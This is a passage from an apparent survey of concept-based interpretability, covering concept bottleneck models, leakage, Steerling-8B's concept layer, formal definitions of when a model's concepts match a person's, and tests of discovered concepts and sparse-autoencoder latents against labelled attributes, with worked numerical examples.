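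Koh and colleagues offer evidence that looking for concepts after training also finds them less accurately. Their linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier got 9.3% of the concept labels wrong, compared with 3.1% for a model trained on the same concepts. Even a good probe doesn't show the user how to alter the activations to change one concept without changing the others.

### Concepts first, then the answer

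In an ordinary network, *h*(*x*) is an activation whose entries have no agreed meaning, and *g* computes the output from it. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), *h*(*x*) is itself a list of concept values, one for each concept the user has named, and *g* sees nothing else. Koh and colleagues convert an existing design by resizing one layer to have as many units as there are concepts. They then train the model with the loss

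loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses).

The task loss penalises wrong answers, and each concept loss penalises the distance between a concept's value and its label. For a bird with a black crown, a common concept loss is −ln of the value for "black crown", which is 0.11 for a value of 0.9 and 2.3 for a value of 0.1. λ sets the weight of the concept losses relative to the task loss.

This is called joint training. In sequential training, *h* learns the concepts first, and *g* then learns from *h*'s predictions. In independent training, *g* learns from the true concept labels and receives *h*'s predictions as input only when the model is in use.

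Koh and colleagues tried all three on grading arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and on identifying 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

| Model | Error in knee grade (root mean square, grades 0–3) | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| CBM, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| CBM, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
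| CBM, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential CBM matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. Radiologists use the same signs to assign the grade, so the list of concepts was close to complete. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy. Joint training closed most of the gap by letting the network adjust its concepts to suit the task, so the adjusted values may contain information other than the intended concepts.

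### Correcting a concept

If a user sees that a concept value is wrong, they can replace it and let *g* recompute the answer. Suppose a CBM has to choose between an American goldfinch and a yellow warbler, and the photograph shows a goldfinch with its head in shadow. (The weights and values are invented.)

| Concept | Weight for goldfinch | Weight for warbler | Predicted value | After correction |
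|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Black crown | 3 | −1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Constant | 0 | 3 | | |

The goldfinch score is 0.9 + 0.3 + 1.6 = 2.8. The warbler score is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.8 + 3 = 3.0, so the model answers "warbler". A birdwatcher who can make out the black crown can correct this without knowing the species, by setting the black crown value to 1. The goldfinch score rises to 5.5 and the warbler score falls to 2.1, so the answer changes to "goldfinch".

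Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying in the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee signs reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird classifiers also improved, but needed several corrections for a large gain. These results probably overstate how much real experts would help, since the simulated corrections were always right.

Corrections can also reduce accuracy. In one joint model for the knees, λ was so small that the concept values drifted from their labels, and *g* learned to use the drifted values. Replacing them with the true values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. Independent training gave the best results once every concept was correct, presumably because *g* had learned from true values, but for the knees it did slightly worse than the other two methods with no corrections. The choice of training method therefore depends on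 whether someone will be available to correct the concepts.

A correction changes a value inside the model and doesn't show what causes what in the world. If swelling merely accompanies arthritis, correcting a CBM's value for knee swelling to "present" can make its arthritis grade more accurate, even though causing swelling wouldn't give anyone arthritis.

### Richer concepts and cheaper labels

A single number per concept can carry only limited information, and someone has to supply all the concept labels. Later designs relax one of these two restrictions.

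The concept embedding model (CEM), from 2022, gives each concept a vector. From each photograph, the network computes one vector for "black crown present", another for "black crown absent", and a probability *p* that the crown is black. It passes on the mixture

*p* × (present vector) + (1 − *p*) × (absent vector).

If the vectors are (2, 1) and (0, −1) and *p* is 0.25, the mixture is (0.5, −0.5). If a user corrects the concept by setting *p* to 1, *g* receives (2, 1). *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that *g* learns to respond to corrections because CEM training includes random ones. Both vectors depend on the photograph, so they can carry details that a yes-or-no label omits. These details improve accuracy, but the user sees only *p* and can't tell what else the vectors contain.

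Label-free CBMs deal with the cost of labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the best-known version, from 2023:

1. A language model lists concepts that might help with the task, and a filter removes unsuitable ones.
2. CLIP scores how well each concept fits each training picture.
3. A new layer on top of an existing, unchanged network learns to reproduce those scores.
4. A linear output layer learns to predict the class from the scores, using few concepts for each class.

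Nobody has to label a picture, but the concepts are only as reliable as CLIP, which may give a high score to something the picture doesn't show. Corrections are also awkward because the values are similarity scores, so a user who can see a black crown still has to decide which number to enter. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and that they need concepts people can put into words and a supporting model that covers the subject, but specialised fields may have neither.

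### When a concept carries something else

Leakage occurs when a concept's value contains information about something other than the concept. Suppose a CBM has to tell cats from dogs using only "tail" and "fur". Nearly all of these animals have both, so the concepts should be useless. But if the network gives "tail" a value of 0.91 for cats and 0.93 for dogs, *g* can separate the animals perfectly. Concept accuracy can't detect this leakage because both values round to a correct "yes".

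Marconato and colleagues illustrate leakage with dSprites, a set of simple pictures, each showing one white shape on a black background. A network learns to predict shape and size from full labels while the shape stays in the centre. After this training ends, the shapes appear towards the top-right or bottom-left corner instead. A second predictor receives only the network's values for shape and size and predicts which corner is nearer. It does better than guessing, although those values should carry no information about position. Because the network trained only on centred shapes, its training did not teach it to ignore position.

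They define leakage as the advantage of the best predictor that sees the concept values *M* over the best one that sees nothing:

Λ = max E[ln *q*(*Y* | *M*)] − max E[ln *r*(*Y*)].

*Y* is the label (the corner), *q* and *r* are the probabilities that the two predictors give to the correct label, and E is the average over pictures. With two equally common corners, the uninformed predictor always gives each corner a probability of 50%, so its average log probability is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the other predictor uses the concept values to give one corner a probability of 80% every time, and that corner is correct 80% of the time, its average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, so Λ is 0.19.

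Leakage has a lower and an upper bound:

*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ Λ ≤ *I*(*G*; *Y*),

where *G* stands for the properties the concepts were supposed to exclude, in this case position. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Position settles which corner is nearer, so the upper bound is ln 2, or 0.69. If the network always gives the same concept values for the same picture, Λ equals the lower bound.

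Marconato and colleagues then argue that if Λ is zero, the concepts contain no information about position. The argument depends on *I*(*M*; *Y*) ≥ *I*(*M*; *G*), which they derive from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. But this gets the inequality backwards. The concept values are related to the label only through position, which makes a chain *M* – *G* – *Y*, and for such a chain the theorem gives

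*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *G*).

The concepts can reveal less about the label than about position, but not more. The version that Marconato and colleagues published in the journal *Entropy* contains the same mistake.

Zero leakage for one label doesn't show that a concept carries nothing extra. For example, a shape might appear at one of four equally likely spots, just above or just below the diagonal from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, near either end. If the value for "size" is slightly higher whenever the shape is above the line, it carries 0.69 nats of information about position but none about which corner is nearer. Λ is therefore zero when the label is the nearer corner, but if someone later reuses the concepts to predict whether the shape is above the line, they will leak completely. Testing several labels, or training a probe to predict position directly, is safer. Concepts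 that contain no information about position can't leak it, and concepts that fully match the user's contain none.

In most real tasks, a concept should help predict the answer. A black crown is good evidence of a goldfinch, so an uninformed predictor is the wrong baseline. Espinosa Zarlenga instead compares the concept's value with its true label. Task leakage occurs if the value contains more information about the answer than the label does, and inter-concept leakage occurs if it contains more about another concept than the label does. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) propose a score for each kind in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*.

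### Seeing the attribute or recalling the species

A CBM can also predict a concept without using the part of the image that shows it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc explanation methods to CBMs and found that the models' concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

To produce the usual bird labels, Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy ones by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. A network can therefore learn to recognise a crow and fill in all 112 attributes from memory, instead of detecting each one in the photograph. Both methods will give a low concept error on new photographs of the same species, so the 3.1% error is little evidence of which one the network has learned.

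*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to tell the two apart, with 38,400 generated pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator asked for this bird tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures together from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of a bird that plausibly has a yellow crown. They kept the pictures similar in the early steps and let them diverge later. A second model and human annotators then removed pictures in which the change had failed.

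The tested CBMs could not reliably detect the changed attributes. Given the yellow-crowned blue jay, one CBM returned exactly the attributes it had learned for blue jays, including a blue crown. CBMs trained on labels for individual photographs also failed, so majority voting doesn't fully explain the failures. Models that link images and text, which label-free CBMs depend on, were also unreliable. Some errors may occur because the pictures are synthetic, but unfamiliar image quality alone wouldn't explain why a model returns the attributes of the original species.

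An earlier test by Koh and colleagues was more encouraging. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the CBMs misclassified 48–50%. Many species share each concept, so no single background predicts a concept well. But the test didn't change the birds' attributes, so a CBM could still do well by predicting attributes from the species.

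Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, try to let the user see what each concept stands for in the model. Their model cuts a picture into parts and matches each part to one of a limited set of learned example images, called prototypes. Each prototype has a fixed list of concepts, which the matching part inherits. If only two prototypes are marked "red", the model labels a part "red" when it matches either one, and a person can check both images. To keep a prototype from carrying hidden information, the model recomputes the prototype's internal representation from the image the user sees.

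On bird photographs, this model identified 63.4% of the species correctly, compared with 63.6% for a CBM and 64.5% for an ordinary network. On celebrity faces, its concept accuracy was about three points below the CBM's. The model's main benefit is that people can repair it. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on coloured digits with deliberately wrong concept labels. This produced faulty prototypes, such as a picture of one digit labelled as another. Relabelling them raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

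Accuracy improves with more prototypes, but a person can inspect only so many. The user also sees which prototype the model chose but not why, because a neural network computes the similarity. For the bird images, the whole picture is a single part, so each prototype is an entire bird with a list of attributes. The model can therefore match a yellow-crowned blue jay to an ordinary blue jay.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

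Leakage can help when the user's list of concepts leaves out something the task requires. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, which also gives *g* 500 unlabelled values, identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well as the CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, that few people will accept such a loss of accuracy, and that some leakage is therefore necessary.

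*g* may rely on the 500 values and ignore corrections to the 22, as hybrid models usually do. To prevent this, training includes an extra loss that penalises the model if its answer is still wrong after every concept is replaced with its true value. With this loss, correcting concepts improved the hybrid's accuracy, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the CBM with all 22 concepts corrected. The hybrid also weighted the concepts much as the CBM did. For each species, the two models' five largest weights had 4.3 concepts in common on average, about as many as for two CBMs from different training runs. Without the extra loss, the average was 2.0.

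This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but weaker evidence that the explanation remains adequate. The two models predict the 22 concepts about equally well, so most of the hybrid's extra 26 points must come from unnamed values, even if each has a small weight. The hybrid is right more often but explains less of what it does. A model that computes its answer from 22 yes-or-no values does account for that answer from the concepts onwards, even when it is wrong, although Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no model can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list of concepts.

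### A language model with a concept library

No hand-made list could cover everything a language model writes about. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues had language models tag millions of documents and merged the tags into the library of more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, not at which word. Training therefore combines the values *k* at the passage's tokens into one probability that the concept occurs at least once:

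1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)…(1 − *k*ₙ).

For three tokens with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. (Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, and the product covers only those.)

Just before the output layer, the model splits its activation into three parts:

activation = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

The first part adds up the directions of the labelled concepts, each multiplied by its value. The second does the same for a much larger set of directions without labels, and the residual is what remains. Because the output layer is linear, the score of every possible next word splits into the same three parts. In an invented example, "goal" gets a score of 3.0, with 1.5 from "football", 0.2 from "informal tone", 0.8 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Setting "football" to zero and leaving the rest alone would lower the score by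 exactly 1.5, the amount attributed to that concept.

The parts add up exactly because the residual is defined as the remainder, and they would do so even if the concept directions were random. The important quantity is the share of the score that comes from accurately named concepts. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the residual during training to discourage the model from relying on it, and they report that more of the prediction goes through concepts in larger models. But that share includes the unknown concepts, which are no easier to interpret than the unnamed latents of a sparse autoencoder. Known concepts can still leak other information, like the "sports" variable that also encodes gender.

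Adding the concept layer appears to reduce capability only modestly. In matched comparisons over a thousandfold range of computing power, the loss was small and didn't grow with scale. At eight billion parameters, the layer accounts for 4% of the model. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because that gap also reflects the difference in computing power, the matched comparisons are a better measure of the concept layer's effect.

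## What it means for a model's concept to match a user's

Concept bottleneck models learn their concepts from labels, so an obvious test of a concept is how often it agrees with the labels on new pictures. A concept can pass this test and still mean something different from its name.

Suppose a zoo has 50 photographs of elephants, all grey, and 50 of flamingos, none grey. Someone trains a model to predict "grey" and then to recognise elephants from that value alone. The unit called "grey" might respond to colour or to trunks. Either way, its output matches all 100 labels, and more photographs like these wouldn't show which it responds to. Then the zoo adds photographs of 10 grey wolves and 10 elephants covered in red dust. The unit gets all 20 new labels right if it responds to colour and all 20 wrong if it responds to trunks.

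The model with the trunk unit recognises elephants better. It accepts the dusty elephants and rejects the wolves, while the model with the colour unit gets all 20 animals wrong. But a user who reads the trunk model's explanation as "elephant, because grey" will wrongly expect it to mistake a wolf for an elephant.

*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) gives the example of a "cow" concept that may come to depend on mountains because it was learned from photographs taken in Switzerland. Colamonaco and colleagues warn that a concept labelled "has stripes" may rely on the background.

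### Transferring names from the person to the model

Marconato and colleagues define a match in terms of communication. A person can understand a model's concepts if they can label those concepts with the names of their own without changing what the names mean. In this framework, factors in the world produce an input, such as a photograph. The model and the person encode it separately, the model as a list of values and the person as named concepts. With a post-hoc explainer, the person has to name the values the explainer extracts, not the raw activations.

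The factors that produce data can differ from the concepts a person uses to describe it. The wavelengths of light that reach a camera help determine the photograph, but a colour-blind person can't tell some of them apart. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people don't know about them and think in terms of redness. A model that recovered those processes would be accurate but wouldn't help a shopper. Marconato and colleagues therefore compare the model's concepts with the person's, which that person understands by definition.

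*Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (2024) argues that the concepts people use for real tasks are often combinations of the factors behind the data, and that one may cause another. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) proposes recovering only the concepts someone cares about, a more modest goal than recovering every factor.

### Two conditions for a match

Marconato and colleagues explain how names transfer by imagining a person who has a set of knobs, one for each of the person's concepts, and a display of the model's values. Turning the "colour" knob changes an object's colour and nothing else. If one value changes in response, and the person can understand how it changes, they can call that value "colour".

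Let *H*ᵢ be one of the person's concepts, *M*ⱼ the model's value for it, and *N*ⱼ independent random noise. For a match, the value must have the form

*M*ⱼ = μⱼ(*H*ᵢ, *N*ⱼ)

and meet two conditions:

1. As long as *H*ᵢ stays fixed, *M*ⱼ doesn't respond when someone forcibly changes the other concepts.
2. As *H*ᵢ increases, the average of *M*ⱼ over the noise always rises or always falls.

In an invented example, each picture shows one object. Its colour runs from blue (0) to red (1), and its shape is either a square (0) or a circle (1). The last three columns are candidates for the model's "colour" value:

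| Colour | Shape | Rescaled copy | Mixture | Scrambled copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |

The rescaled copy, 5 minus twice the colour, meets both conditions. The user only has to learn that its value falls as the object becomes redder. It would still meet both conditions with some random noise added, because its average value would fall steadily with redness.

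The mixture is the average of colour and shape. It fails the first condition because changing either one changes its value, so a value of 0.5 could mean a red square or a blue circle.

The scrambled copy depends only on colour, so it meets the first condition. It even has a different value for each colour, so it loses no information. But as the object gets redder, the value drops from 0.6 to 0.1 and then jumps to 0.9. A user who sees the value rise can't tell whether the object has become redder or bluer, so the copy fails the second condition.

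The trunk unit fails the first condition as a match for "grey". If a wolf replaces the elephant and the colour stays grey, the unit's value drops from 1 to 0. The zoo's original photographs couldn't show this because colour and species always changed together. The condition concerns forced changes, so two concepts can be correlated in the data and still each have a match.

### Why disentanglement is not enough

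Researchers had already tried to make each value in a network respond to only one factor, a property called disentanglement, partly so that people could understand the results. Marconato and colleagues show that disentanglement corresponds to the first condition alone.

Their measure is the largest shift in the model's value when one concept is fixed and the others are forcibly changed. In the example, suppose all six combinations are equally common. With colour fixed at 0, the mixture averages 0.25 over the two shapes. Forcing the shape to be a square gives 0, and forcing it to be a circle gives 0.5, so the shift is 0.25. Fixing shape instead also gives a largest shift of 0.25, so holding either concept fixed doesn't stop the other from changing the mixture. The scrambled copy has a shift of zero when colour is fixed, so it gets a perfect score even though nobody could read its value.

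The measure also doesn't always detect a missing concept. Marconato and colleagues require at least one model value for each concept that the person should be able to recognise, and allow several copies. A model with two copies of colour and none of shape would get a perfect disentanglement score but fail this requirement.

Meeting the first condition also rules out leakage, because a value that depends only on its own concept and independent noise can't carry extra information about anything else. But avoiding leakage doesn't guarantee a match, since the scrambled copy leaks nothing about shape and still isn't a match. Even a model that meets the condition on its training data may leak on pictures unlike that data, as with the off-centre shapes in dSprites.

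### Concepts that work as a group

Sometimes a model mixes concepts in a way that people can follow. Suppose a person describes an object's position as 3 units across and 4 up, and the model stores it as a distance of 5 and an angle of 53° from the horizontal. If the object moves to 0 across and stays 4 up, the distance changes to 4 and the angle to 90°. Each of the model's values depends on both of the person's values, so neither meets the first condition on its own.

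Marconato and colleagues handle such cases with block-wise alignment. They put "across" and "up" in one block and match it to a block containing distance and angle. Values can mix within a block but not between blocks, so changing the object's colour must not change distance or angle. The second condition now requires that the mapping be reversible, on average over the noise, and that the person be able to anticipate its results.

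Reversibility alone would be too weak a requirement. A model could store the position (*x*, *y*) as (*x*² − *y*², 2*xy*), which turns (3, 4) into (−7, 24). If *x* is always positive, a computer can recover the original position exactly, but few people could predict how moving the object would change the stored values. It also matters which concepts share a block, since "nose shape" and "sky colour" would make a confusing pair. Mathematics alone can't check this part of the definition. Marconato and colleagues call compatibility within a block a psychological issue and suggest user studies to test whether people can anticipate a mapping.

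### Concepts that cause one another

Changing one concept may also change another. Heating metal changes its colour, and a person who knows this would hesitate to call a model's value "temperature" if raising the temperature had no effect on the model's value for colour. Suppose a model stores temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit and has a third value for colour. Heating the metal should change all three values, while painting it should change only the colour value.

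This is compatible with the first condition, because heating affects the third value only by changing the metal's actual colour. If someone holds the colour fixed with paint, heating should no longer affect the third value. Block-wise alignment therefore still works when concepts in different blocks cause one another.

A user who wants to reason inside the model needs a stricter match, in which changing a concept's value in the model has the same consequences as changing it in the world. Suppose someone heats grey metal from 20°C to 800°C and it glows red. Translating the result into the model's values gives "800°C, red". If the user instead sets the model's temperature value to 800°C and the model computes the consequences with no link between temperature and colour, the result is "800°C, grey". This mismatch can occur even if the model's temperature and colour values both match the user's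 concepts when the model processes pictures.

When the two routes agree for every such change, the model's causal structure is called a causal abstraction of the person's. Ordinary concept bottleneck models often lack the links between concepts that this requires. Colamonaco and colleagues note that most of these models treat concepts as independent, so correcting one leaves the others unchanged. In their prototype model, correcting a concept can rule out every prototype that has it wrong, which may correct other concepts too. But those links reflect which concepts the prototypes have in common, and may not reflect what causes what.

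Causal abstraction also means little without a limit on how complex the translation can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a sufficiently complex translation between a neural network and an algorithm always exists, and its experiments find such translations even for networks that can't do the task. This strongly supports something like the second condition, without which almost any model could count as a match.

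### Whose concepts count

Because Marconato and colleagues define a match relative to one person, the same explanation can match a doctor's concepts but not a patient's. A post-hoc explainer could fit separate extractors for each person, while a concept bottleneck model uses one vocabulary fixed during training. The definition doesn't settle whose concepts should take priority, and matching a person's concepts exactly isn't always desirable. If the patient calls both bulging blood vessels and laser scars "damage", an explanation that matches the patient's concept perfectly would hide a difference that the doctor needs.

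Labels from public datasets, crowd workers or language models may not reflect what a particular user means by a concept. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on such labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from the user, or asking the user only about the concepts that match worst. How to find those concepts without the user's labels is unsolved.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) treats matching as a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a probability for each possible version of the model and updates it using the user's labels. In the zoo example, if the colour unit and the trunk unit each start at 50%, they stay there after the 100 original labels because both agree with all of them. A single dusty elephant labelled "not grey" would rule out the trunk unit, assuming no errors, so the choice of examples can matter much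 more than their number.

Fokkema and colleagues calculate how many labels are enough under favourable conditions. They assume that an earlier method has already separated the factors, so that each of the model's variables corresponds to one concept. The remaining task is to match the variables to the user's concepts and learn how their values relate. For each concept, they predict the user's labels from all the variables, with a penalty that favours using only one variable. They then choose the one-to-one assignment of variables to concepts that has the largest total weight in these predictions.

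Suppose "colour" has a weight of 0.9 on the first variable and 0.8 on the second, and "shape" has weights of 0.8 and 0.1. Both concepts have their larger weight on the first variable. Assigning the first variable to colour and the second to shape gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. The reverse gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the method assigns the first variable to shape and the second to colour.

On computer-generated images of objects, the linear version of this method assigned 49% of the variables incorrectly with 10 labelled examples, 34% with 20 and 3% with 100. Finding the right variable was easier than estimating its value accurately. Even with 10,000 examples, the linear version explained only 44% of the variation in the true values, compared with 65% for a neural network.

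The method needs no interventions, but its guarantee holds only if the variables are nearly uncorrelated. In the simplest case, every correlation must be below 1/14, or about 0.07. The method worked in tests with much higher correlations, but no method could separate two perfectly correlated variables, like colour and trunks in the zoo's first 100 photographs.

A few known pairs can also be enough to match concepts between two models. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) object that researchers use "concept alignment" for several different properties. One is translation, where one model's activations can be rebuilt from the other's concepts. Another is a one-to-one match between the concepts. They also distinguish agreement on each input from agreement only in the overall distribution. For example, two "grey" concepts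 could each be active for half of the photographs, but opposite halves.

In experiments comparing models with each other, neither training for translation nor training for matching concepts reliably produced the other. Training only on overall distributions failed to match real activations input by input, but adding known pairs for 1% of the data fixed this. The same distinctions apply to a person and a model. A model's values may contain everything needed to work out a person's concepts even if no single value matches a single concept.

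### Matters of degree

Many concepts have no sharp boundary. Suppose a person rates three cars 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for "sporty" and the model gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. The order is the same, so the model meets the second condition. But a user who takes 0.5 as the dividing line will read the model's scores as meaning that none of the cars is sporty. For fuzzy concepts, the user also needs to know what the numbers mean. Marconato and colleagues allow for stricter versions of the second condition where an application needs them.

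*Foundations of Interpretable Models* offers one way to define the scale, as the probability that something belongs to the concept. A value of 0.9 for "red" then means a 90% chance that the object is red. This works for a blurry photograph of a car that is either red or blue, but less well for an orange car, which the user may see clearly and still consider only partly red. The paper allows a separate variable for "red intensity", which would distinguish how red an object is from how likely it is to be red.

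The second condition can also be too strict. Hues form a circle, so they have no natural starting point, and categories such as "square", "heart" and "ellipse" have no order at all. A model can give each category its own value, and block-wise alignment covers this case. The more flexible version of Fokkema and colleagues' method drops the requirement of a steady rise or fall. Given enough data, it can learn any reversible relation between a variable and a concept, so it could learn to translate the scrambled copy back into colours and show the user the result. A steady rise or fall is therefore a safe requirement for values that people read directly, but software can sometimes translate the values for them, in which case they depend on the translation being right.

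### Turning the knobs in practice

A researcher can change the colour in a computer-generated picture and render the scene again. For a photograph, someone has to find or make a second picture that differs in only one concept, for example by editing the first. Marconato and colleagues leave open how to collect such changes for a person's own concepts.

The knob test is also difficult in principle, because a single change in a concept can correspond to many changes in the world. A designer can make a car sportier by lowering the roof or by adding a spoiler. If the model's value for sportiness responds to the spoiler but not the roof, the test result depends on which change the researcher chose. A thorough test would have to cover the different ways the user thinks a car can become sportier.

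Marconato and colleagues point out that if the model's values match the person's, changing each concept once is enough to pair them up, so 20 concepts need 20 changes. If the model mixes 20 yes-or-no concepts together, they estimate that learning the translation could take up to 2²⁰ examples, or about a million.

They also discuss measuring a match by predicting the person's concepts from the model's values with a linear formula and checking that each value helps predict only one concept. A high score implies both conditions, but the test can miss a nonlinear match. They prefer to test the conditions separately. They first measure how little other concepts affect each value, then use a rank correlation to check whether larger changes in the concept produce larger changes in the value.

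The second step is stricter than the condition it is meant to test. Suppose the model's value is the square root of the concept's value, so it always rises with the concept. For concept values of 0, 1 and 3, the model's values are 0, 1 and 1.73. Going from 1 to 3 changes the concept more than going from 0 to 1 does (2 against 1), but it changes the model's value less (0.73 against 1). The rank correlation between the changes over the three possible pairs is therefore only 0.5, even though the model's value meets the second condition. Ranking the values themselves instead of the changes would give a correlation of 1.

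Marconato and colleagues know of no suitable measure for concepts that depend on one another. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) raises the same problem with disentanglement measures, which usually assume that researchers know the true factors and that each factor should have one dimension. Complex human concepts learned from natural data don't fit those assumptions. If two concepts are inherently entangled, no representation can separate them cleanly, so a low score may reflect the concepts as much as the model.

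### How close a match needs to be

People often communicate without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, so Marconato and colleagues don't require a perfect match. The match also needs to cover only what the explanations mention. If a model sorts apples by ripeness, its "red" has to match the user's when applied to apples, but its "blue" may not need to match because the explanations may never mention it.

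*Foundations of Interpretable Models* also treats understanding as a matter of degree, but tests the reasoning as well as the concepts. A model is more interpretable to a user when reasoning in the user's vocabulary and reasoning in the model's give matching answers on more inputs. Checking every input is infeasible even for a tiny image, since 100 black-or-white pixels allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Ten yes-or-no concepts allow only 1,024 combinations, so the check becomes feasible if the concepts keep the information that matters and their translations are sound.

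A user may misunderstand an explanation even when its concepts match their own perfectly. Marconato and colleagues mention inattention, confusion and too much information as possible reasons.

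## How well discovered concepts match human labels

Discovery methods don't use concept labels, so researchers can use the labels to test them. They can run a method on a model, take inputs that people have labelled, and check whether any discovered concepts match the labels. A good match means that the method found a distinction people also make. A poor match is harder to interpret, because the method may have failed, the model may never have represented the labelled concept, or the concept it did represent may have no label.

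### Pictures built from known shapes

Yeh and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty in an early test by making the pictures themselves. Each of 15 shapes, such as a cross, had a 50% chance of appearing in a picture, in a random colour and position. They trained a network to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was "yes" when the picture contained either shape 2 or shape 3 but not both. To predict the labels, the network had to recognise those five shapes but could ignore the other ten.

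Each discovery method then returned five directions. To test whether a direction detected a shape, Yeh and colleagues measured how far each patch of a picture lay along it and predicted that the shape was present if the largest value passed a threshold. Their alignment score is the average accuracy of the best direction for each of the five shapes. Guessing would score about 0.5, since each shape is in half of the pictures.

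Graduate students also looked at the ten patches nearest to each direction and chose which of the 15 shapes the patches had in common. Eight students judged each method.

| Method | Alignment score | Relevant shapes recovered by students (of 5) | Answers matching the most common answer (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 0.98 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 0.88 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| k-means | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
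| ACE | 0.74 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

The students who judged ACE mostly agreed with one another but recovered only three of the five shapes, partly because two of ACE's directions showed the same shape. Agreement among users is therefore evidence that a concept is clear, but not that the network's predictions depend on it. However, the test favours Yeh and colleagues' own method, which looks for directions that preserve the network's predictions. A direction that perfectly detected one of the ten irrelevant shapes counted as an error.

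### Matching latents to labelled attributes

Nobody has a complete list of what matters in a real photograph, but some collections have detailed labels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations that CLIP and DINOv2 produced for photographs from two such collections. CUB contains bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as belly pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

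They treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector that says "yes" whenever its value is above zero, and compare it with each attribute using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision falls when the latent is active on pictures without the attribute, and recall falls when the latent is inactive on pictures with it. Like IoU, F1 ignores pictures where the latent is inactive and the attribute is absent, so a latent can't score well on a rare attribute just by staying inactive.

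The simplest approach is to pick the latent with the highest F1 for each attribute. But a concept can split across several latents, in which case each one alone looks like a poor match. In an invented example, there are ten pictures, and the birds in the first four have striped bellies:

| Latents | Active on pictures | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
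| B | 3, 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Klotz and colleagues therefore let several latents cover an attribute jointly. They join the latents by logical OR, so the group is active when any latent in it is. Testing every possible group would take too long, so they build one step by step. They pick the latent that best matches the attribute, set aside the pictures it covers, and repeat with the remaining pictures until the F1 of the whole group stops rising.

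In the example, a search that chose latents by F1 would start with C. No later addition could remove C's two wrong pictures, so the group would stay at 0.80. Klotz and colleagues get better results by choosing each latent with F0.5, a version of the score that gives precision more weight than recall. A and B then score 0.83 each and C scores 0.71, so the search picks A, then B, and reaches a score of 1. They recommend groups of up to three latents. When they allowed 20, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer.

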